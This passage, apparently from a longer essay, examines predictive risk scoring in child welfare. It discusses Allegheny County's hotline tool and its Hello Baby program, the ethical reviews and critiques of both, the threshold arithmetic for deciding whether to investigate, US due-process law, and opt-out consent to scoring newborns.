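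Public opposition seems to have mattered most in Denmark, where the plan was to score families whom nobody had reported. New Zealand's study would also have scored such families, but the minister stopped it on ethical grounds months before the public heard of it. Agencies can justify a hotline tool more easily, because somebody has already raised a concern and staff must decide how to respond. The effects of legal risk are usually less visible. No court appears to have ordered an agency to stop using any of these tools, but the developers of Denmark's other model, Decision Support, put their next pilot on hold because of doubts about the law.

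Outside vendors supplied both AURA and Rapid Safety Feedback. Buying a model can leave an agency without the knowledge to check it, and a director who inherits the contract has less reason to defend it. Two cases are too few to show that vendors build worse models, and Eckerd's explanation about bad data would apply to any developer.

### The cases nobody reports

These cases can't be used to estimate how often the tools fail, because reporters investigate tools that miss a child's death or score large numbers of families as dangerous, and rarely write about those that make no difference. StateScoop noted that the ACLU had counted agencies in at least 11 states using predictive tools, and there is little public record of most of those tools.

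The number of failures reported also depends on the source. In July 2026, PMC Intelligence Desk promised readers "four jurisdictions, four failures". In the later installment, Project Milk Carton called its four examples "cautionary cases", and one was Allegheny, where the tool is still in use. Favorable accounts also depend on who gives them. Eckerd told Congress about Hillsborough County, where deaths had fallen, and agencies have little reason to publicize a pilot that disappointed them.

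An agency's decision to end a tool is also not evidence of how the tool affected children. To measure that in Illinois or Oregon, researchers would have to compare similar families with and without the score, or at least track investigations, removals and injuries before and after the tool was dropped. Illinois stopped using its tool in December 2017 and Oregon in June 2022, so researchers could still do this with the agencies' records, much as Rittenhouse and colleagues did for the launch of Allegheny's tool.

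## Arguments of principle about acting on a forecast

New Zealand's minister and the Danish public rejected scoring plans before learning how well the plans worked. Their objections were about what a government should be allowed to do with a forecast about a family, so better data would not have resolved them.

### The ethical review in Allegheny

Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill reviewed the Allegheny tool before its launch and judged it "ethically appropriate", subject to their recommendations. Their review, which the county published in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, compares the tool with what the county would do otherwise. Screeners already decide which families to investigate, and they too make mistakes, have biases and stigmatize people. A flaw in the tool therefore counts against it only if the alternatives do better. The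 reviewers believed that a predictive risk model makes fewer errors than checklists or experienced staff, so they thought that not using one was ethically problematic.

They also argued that a hotline call weakens the usual case for asking consent, because it gives the county some reason to look into the reported family. Scoring only reported families also limits how many people's records the software opens. If a diligent screener could already read the same records, the tool only makes a permitted search more effective.

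Their approval came with conditions. The county had to train staff to expect some scores to be wrong and to avoid looking only for evidence that confirmed a score. It had to leave room for professional judgment, restrict access to the scores and keep monitoring the tool. The help that followed had to be reasonably effective, supportive and no more intrusive than necessary. The county also had to fund the work properly and not treat the tool as a chance to cut staff.

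Comparing the tool with the workers is the right way to begin, since no perfect screener is available. But the result depends on evidence, and Dare and Gambrill wrote before the developers corrected their inflated accuracy figures. Stapleton and colleagues later found that neither the first version's scores nor the workers were clearly better. Even a more accurate tool could shift errors onto different families, or use records that it seems unfair to hold against someone for life.

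The reviewers were least convincing on race. They argued that the tool differs from predictive policing because a high score leads to further inquiry and help, not punishment. An investigation can also lead to a child's removal from home, which few parents would consider help. The reviewers also cited evidence that field screens, which are visits made before a screening decision, reduced racial disparities. But the county stopped requiring them for all children aged four to six when it launched the tool.

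Dare and Gambrill asked what good it does to identify more children at risk without effective help for them, and compared this to diagnosing more asthma without treating it effectively. The county replied that its immediate concern was identifying the right children for investigation, and that the investigation was itself the intervention. This reply leaves open whether investigations make children safer.

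The reviewers belonged to the winning consortium, which is a reason to check their premises. Dare had also coauthored a 2012 report on the New Zealand model with Rhema Vaithianathan. *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare* (2018), by the advocacy group NCCPR, compares him to an umpire who helps coach one of the teams. Critics still have to answer the argument about alternatives, because it doesn't depend on who makes it.

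### Keddell and Roberts

Emily Keddell, a social work researcher at the University of Otago, argued in *The ethics of predictive risk modelling in the Aotearoa/New Zealand child welfare context* (2015) that a predictive risk model would use people's information without consent and stigmatize families, with no clear evidence of a benefit large enough to outweigh these problems. She also warned that a government that looks for risk in individual families may neglect the social causes of harm, such as poverty.

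Keddell's *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) focuses on the data. Agencies disagree about what counts as abuse, and their records reflect many subjective decisions. A model turns those decisions into a number that looks like a fact about the family. Keddell also fears that workers will take the blame for decisions that software partly determined.

One reply is that caseworkers learn from the same flawed history. Keddell accepts that many of her criticisms apply to people too, but thinks that an algorithm makes the flaws harder to discuss. This is only partly true in Allegheny, where auditors could rerun the model on old referrals and measure its racial gap, which nobody can do with a screener. But a screener can explain a decision to a colleague, while the software displays only a number or a label.

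Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to the child protection system that uses the tools. In *Torn Apart* (2022), she calls it "family policing" and argues that it punishes poor and Black families for their circumstances. She wants to abolish it and support families directly. She does not consider better targeting an improvement, because it makes the system more efficient and seemingly scientific, and therefore harder to shrink. In *Digitizing the Carceral State* (2019), her review of Eubanks's book, she adds that forecasts based on an unequal past help perpetuate that inequality.

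The best reply is that agencies still receive more than four million referrals a year and must choose among them until the system changes. A tool that prevents needless visits helps families now. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in Allegheny narrowed mainly because the county investigated a smaller share of Black families. In the larger Colorado trial, the tool did not change how many children the county investigated, so scoring does not always enlarge the system.

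Roberts could accept those findings and still object, since a fairer system might survive longer. But she has to explain who would respond to a credible call that a child is being beaten. Supporters of the tools have to explain why the county wouldn't protect more children by spending the money on rent or childcare.

### How high a risk justifies a visit?

Anyone who accepts some role for the score has to choose a threshold. Let *r* be the chance that a child will come to harm if nobody investigates. Let *M* be the cost of a missed harm, and *C* the cost of a needless investigation, meaning a visit to a child who would have been safe anyway. Suppose that a visit always prevents the harm. Leaving families alone then costs *rM* per child on average, and investigating them costs (1 − *r*)*C*. The county should investigate if:

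$$rM > (1-r)C \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad r > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

If a missed harm counts nine times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold for investigating a family is a risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. At exactly that risk, 100 investigations prevent 10 harms and disturb 90 safe families. The 10 harms count as much as 90 needless investigations, so the benefit equals the burden.

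The answer changes a lot with the weights. For illustration, this table treats the removal rates of the Colorado tool, 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at a score of 20, as if they were risks of harm:

| A missed harm counts as | Investigate above | Score of 15 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 needless investigation | 50% | No | No |
| 4 needless investigations | 20% | No | Yes |
| 9 needless investigations | 10% | Yes | Yes |
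| 99 needless investigations | 1% | Yes | Yes |

Two people could agree completely about the forecast and disagree about whether to visit anyone at all.

Investigations don't prevent all harm. If visits prevent a share *e* of harms, the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *eM*). With a weight of nine and visits that prevent one harm in five, the threshold rises from 10 to about 36 percent. A county therefore can't work out the right threshold without knowing what share of harms its visits prevent, even if it has chosen the weights carefully.

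Developers can tell a county what each threshold would do, but their statistical skill gives them no special authority to decide how to weigh the two errors. For this reason, the ACLU treats design choices in the Allegheny tool as policy. Elected officials have a better claim to that authority, but they face pressure to avoid another publicized death, while the families who would receive the extra visits have little political power. Officials could reasonably publish the proposed weights and invite comments from families and workers before adopting them. Screeners without a tool also weigh the two errors, so refusing to set weights would leave them hidden and let them vary between screeners.

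### Why the riskiest child may not benefit most

A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, but a county with time for one more visit needs to know how much the visit would change that likelihood. Suppose it is choosing between two children, with these invented risks:

| | Risk without an investigation | Risk with an investigation | Harms prevented per 100 such visits |
|---|---|---|---|
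| Older child with a long agency record | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Baby whose mother would accept treatment | 15% | 8% | 7 |

A ranking by risk puts the older child first, although visiting the baby would do more than three times as much good. The older child's family may already have had every service the agency can offer.

Both children are above the 10 percent threshold, but that threshold applies only if visits always work. With the smaller benefits in the table, a missed harm would have to count about 12 times as much as a needless investigation to justify visiting the baby, and 30 times as much for the older child. If it counts nine times as much, neither visit is justified.

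What the county needs is the difference between two forecasts for the same child:

$$\text{benefit}(x) = P(\text{harm} \mid x,\ \text{no visit}) - P(\text{harm} \mid x,\ \text{visit})$$

The county never sees how the same child fares both with and without an investigation, and randomly withholding investigations from children who may be in danger would be hard to defend. Researchers could instead compare outcomes for children whose calls went to screeners who differ in how readily they investigate, provided the county assigned calls more or less at random.

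Defenders of risk scores reply that a child in little danger has little to gain from an investigation, so risk is a sensible guide until someone measures benefit. An investigator may also have to visit before anyone can tell what would help. These are fair reasons to use the score as one consideration, but they only weakly support sending investigators to the highest-scoring cases by default.

Evidence from home visiting for new parents, a different service, also suggests that the families at highest risk do not always benefit most. In a large federal evaluation, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) found that the programs' effects did not vary much by family characteristics. The programs were voluntary and the children were only 15 months old at follow-up, so the finding may not apply to investigations.

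### Can group statistics justify a visit to one family?

Keddell argues that a risk score threatens a person's right to be treated as an individual. A mother may have a high score because other parents with similar records lost their children, even though she has not harmed the child in question.

In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that an unmarried father was entitled to a hearing on his own fitness as a parent, even if most unmarried fathers were unsuitable. Illinois had taken his children after their mother died, without showing that he was unfit, because state law presumed this of all unmarried fathers.

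Defenders of risk scoring reply that all prediction generalizes. A screener who worries more about a baby than a teenager, or about a parent who uses heroin, is also relying on what happened in other families. If screeners could never use group statistics, they could hardly use their experience. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer argued more generally that even evidence that seems individual depends on generalizations.

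Statistical evidence still differs in some way from an eyewitness account. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one spectator probably got in without paying, but it would seem wrong to hold a randomly chosen spectator liable on that basis. One explanation is that the statistic would be the same whether or not this person had paid, whereas a witness would probably not have reported seeing them climb the fence if they had bought a ticket.

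A caller who describes a child's burns is more like the witness, because the caller would probably have said something else if the child had no burns. A score based only on old records would be the same whether or not the child had burns. The Colorado tools produced scores of this kind, since they ignored the current allegation. The distinction isn't absolute, because callers can lie and the Allegheny model uses the type of allegation.

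A decision to investigate is also not a finding that a parent did anything wrong. Tax agencies choose returns to audit partly by statistics, and few people think being chosen amounts to a conviction. The objection seems strong enough to rule out using a score in place of an allegation or as proof at a removal hearing, but it is weaker against using the score to choose among calls that each describe a possible danger.

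### What US law requires before an investigation

The Supreme Court has protected parents' right to bring up their children since the 1920s. The lead opinion in *Troxel v. Granville* (2000) presumed that fit parents act in their children's best interests. But the right is limited and gives parents little protection at the screening stage.

Courts usually apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedures due process requires. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. But the test applies only if the government is depriving someone of life, liberty or property, and courts have generally not treated an investigation alone as such a deprivation. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court wrote that parents have no constitutional right to be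 free from child abuse investigations. A county therefore probably doesn't have to hold a hearing or disclose a score before it investigates a family.

Parents have much stronger rights when an investigator wants to enter their home. In *Good v. Dauphin County Social Services* (1989), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania applied the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, to officials who entered a home and examined a child for bruises without a warrant. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Interest of Y.W.-B.* (2021) that a judge needs probable cause before ordering parents to let child protection staff inspect their home.

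If an Allegheny family with a score of 20 refuses to let the investigator in, the county has to persuade a judge that it has probable cause, unless there is an emergency. The score would probably not be enough, because it describes how similar families fared rather than what happened in this home. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and Allegheny's judges don't see the scores.

The Constitution restricts state intrusion into families but mostly leaves failures to protect children to legislatures, which have responded with reporting laws and duties to investigate. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state generally has no constitutional duty to protect a child from a parent's violence, even after officials have received reports of it.

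Defenders of risk scores can argue that strict procedures before a visit would delay help for children in danger, and that courts protect parents when more is at stake. This is a good argument against requiring a hearing before every investigation, but a weaker one for keeping the score secret after the case closes. The right to refuse entry also gives little protection to parents who don't know about it or who fear that refusing will make them look guilty.

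### Hello Baby and the offer parents can refuse

If the main objection to risk scoring is that it sends investigators to people's homes, a score that leads only to an offer of help should be easier to justify. Allegheny County has tested this idea since 2020 with Hello Baby, a voluntary program meant to reach families with children under three before anyone calls the hotline. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023), almost 80 percent of deaths and near-deaths from abuse and neglect between 2009 and 2016 involved children under three, and in about half of these cases nobody had made a referral.

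Every new parent can use some of the services. A separate predictive risk model identifies families for more intensive help, which can include a social worker, a peer worker and priority access to other programs. At first, only families with the top score of 20 qualified for the highest tier, called Priority. According to *Hello Baby*, Lysy's retelling of a federal profile, the county later included families with a score of 19.

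*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025), the developers' paper, describes the model as a LASSO regression that predicts removal before a child's third birthday, based on 52,520 births from 2012 to 2015. The model uses birth, child welfare, homelessness and criminal justice records. The developers left out health records because the county has them only for people who use publicly funded services, and this addresses one of the main complaints about the hotline tool.

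The model's AUC is 0.93, much higher than the hotline tool's. The task is also easier, because most newborns' families have little or no history with the agency and are easy to rank as low-risk. Of every 1,000 newborns, about 18 entered foster care by age three. The 50 with the highest scores included about 10 of these children and 40 who stayed at home, so about four in five flags were wrong despite the high AUC.

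Children in the top 5 percent were 5.5 times as likely as the others to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. Choosing the same number of families by poverty or a mother's age gave ratios of about 3. But these events are so rare that, by a calculation from the paper's figures, only about 23 percent occurred in the top group. A program that reached every Priority family and worked perfectly would still fail to prevent most of the tragedies that prompted it.

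Under the threshold formula, a wrong flag matters less when it leads to an offer of help than when it leads to an investigation. At a 20 percent risk, if one missed harm is as bad as nine needless investigations, an investigation has to prevent 44 percent of the harms to be worthwhile. If one missed harm is as bad as 99 unwanted offers of help, an offer has to prevent only 4 percent. This comparison holds only if a family can turn down the offer without consequences.

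Parents often seem to turn the program down. Lery and Benatar (2026) report in *Hello Baby* that outreach staff had contacted 79 percent of Priority families by 2023, that 41 percent of those families enrolled, and that 36 percent of the enrolled families used further services. Of every 100 Priority families, then, about 32 enrolled and 12 used further services. The enrollment rate exceeded the county's goal of 30 percent, but most of the families the model rated as most in need did not join.

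The pressure to accept is harder to measure. The original plan called for "relentless engagement" with Priority families. Deborah Daro, a specialist in preventing child abuse, reviewed the plan for the county in *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (2019). She saw no ethical problem if parents could refuse or leave at any time, but warned that persistent outreach can become intrusive. She noted that about 40 percent of the highest-scoring families might already have an open child welfare case. Parents in those families may worry about what their caseworker will think if they refuse.

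Hello Baby is not fully separate from child protective services, although the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Hello Baby* describes it as "unaffiliated with child protective services." One provider, Healthy Start, must report suspected abuse and consults with child welfare staff about families they share, according to the department's *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement* (2020). Daro worried that staff who know a family is high-risk might forgive less and report more. Any home visitor may have to report abuse, but the score affects which families they visit.

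The county's other reviewer, the technology policy researcher Michael Veale, wanted the county to pledge never to start an investigation because of a score. In *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, Veale (2019) also wanted another route into the program, partly because anyone who knew that a family was receiving the top services could guess its score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) now accepts referrals from families themselves and from doctors, midwives and hospitals.

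### Consent to the score

The county scores a baby about six weeks after birth unless the parents opt out, although parents must agree before they receive services. Hospital staff give parents a handout about the scoring, and the county then mails them a second notice, according to the county's response to the reviews (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020).

Dare and Gambrill's defense of the hotline tool doesn't cover scoring every child at birth. They wrote that nobody has raised a concern in that case, so there would be no independent reason to set aside the usual assumptions about consent. Hello Baby therefore needs parents' permission more than the hotline tool does, yet it takes silence as permission from people recovering from a birth and caring for a newborn.

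NCCPR (2019) objected that, under an early version of the plan, parents would learn from a single postcard that they could opt out. It also asked how long parents had to reply and whether the county would delete a score if they opted out too late. The second notice addresses part of that criticism. NCCPR (2022) still argued that the opt-out design failed the standards of one of the county's own reviewers.

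The best defense of an opt-out rule is that the parents in most trouble may be the least likely to fill in a form, so an opt-in rule would miss the families the county most wants to help. How much that matters depends on how well the program works. In *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) compared babies born after the program's launch with those born earlier. They found significantly fewer investigations and substantiated investigations in the first year of life, but no change in foster care placements, the outcome the model predicts. They say the improvement has to last before anyone can make a stronger claim about its cause.

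The fall in investigations is some evidence against Daro's fear that extra contact would lead to more reports, though a countywide average could hide an increase among Priority families. Because the comparison is before-and-after, other changes could also explain the fall, including the pandemic, which disrupted the program's early years. The comparison covers the whole program, including services open to everyone, so it can't show whether the score added anything.

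The county could ask some parents to opt in, leave others under the present rule, and compare how many high-risk families enroll. If nearly as many enrolled under opt-in, the county would have little reason to score babies without their parents' agreement.
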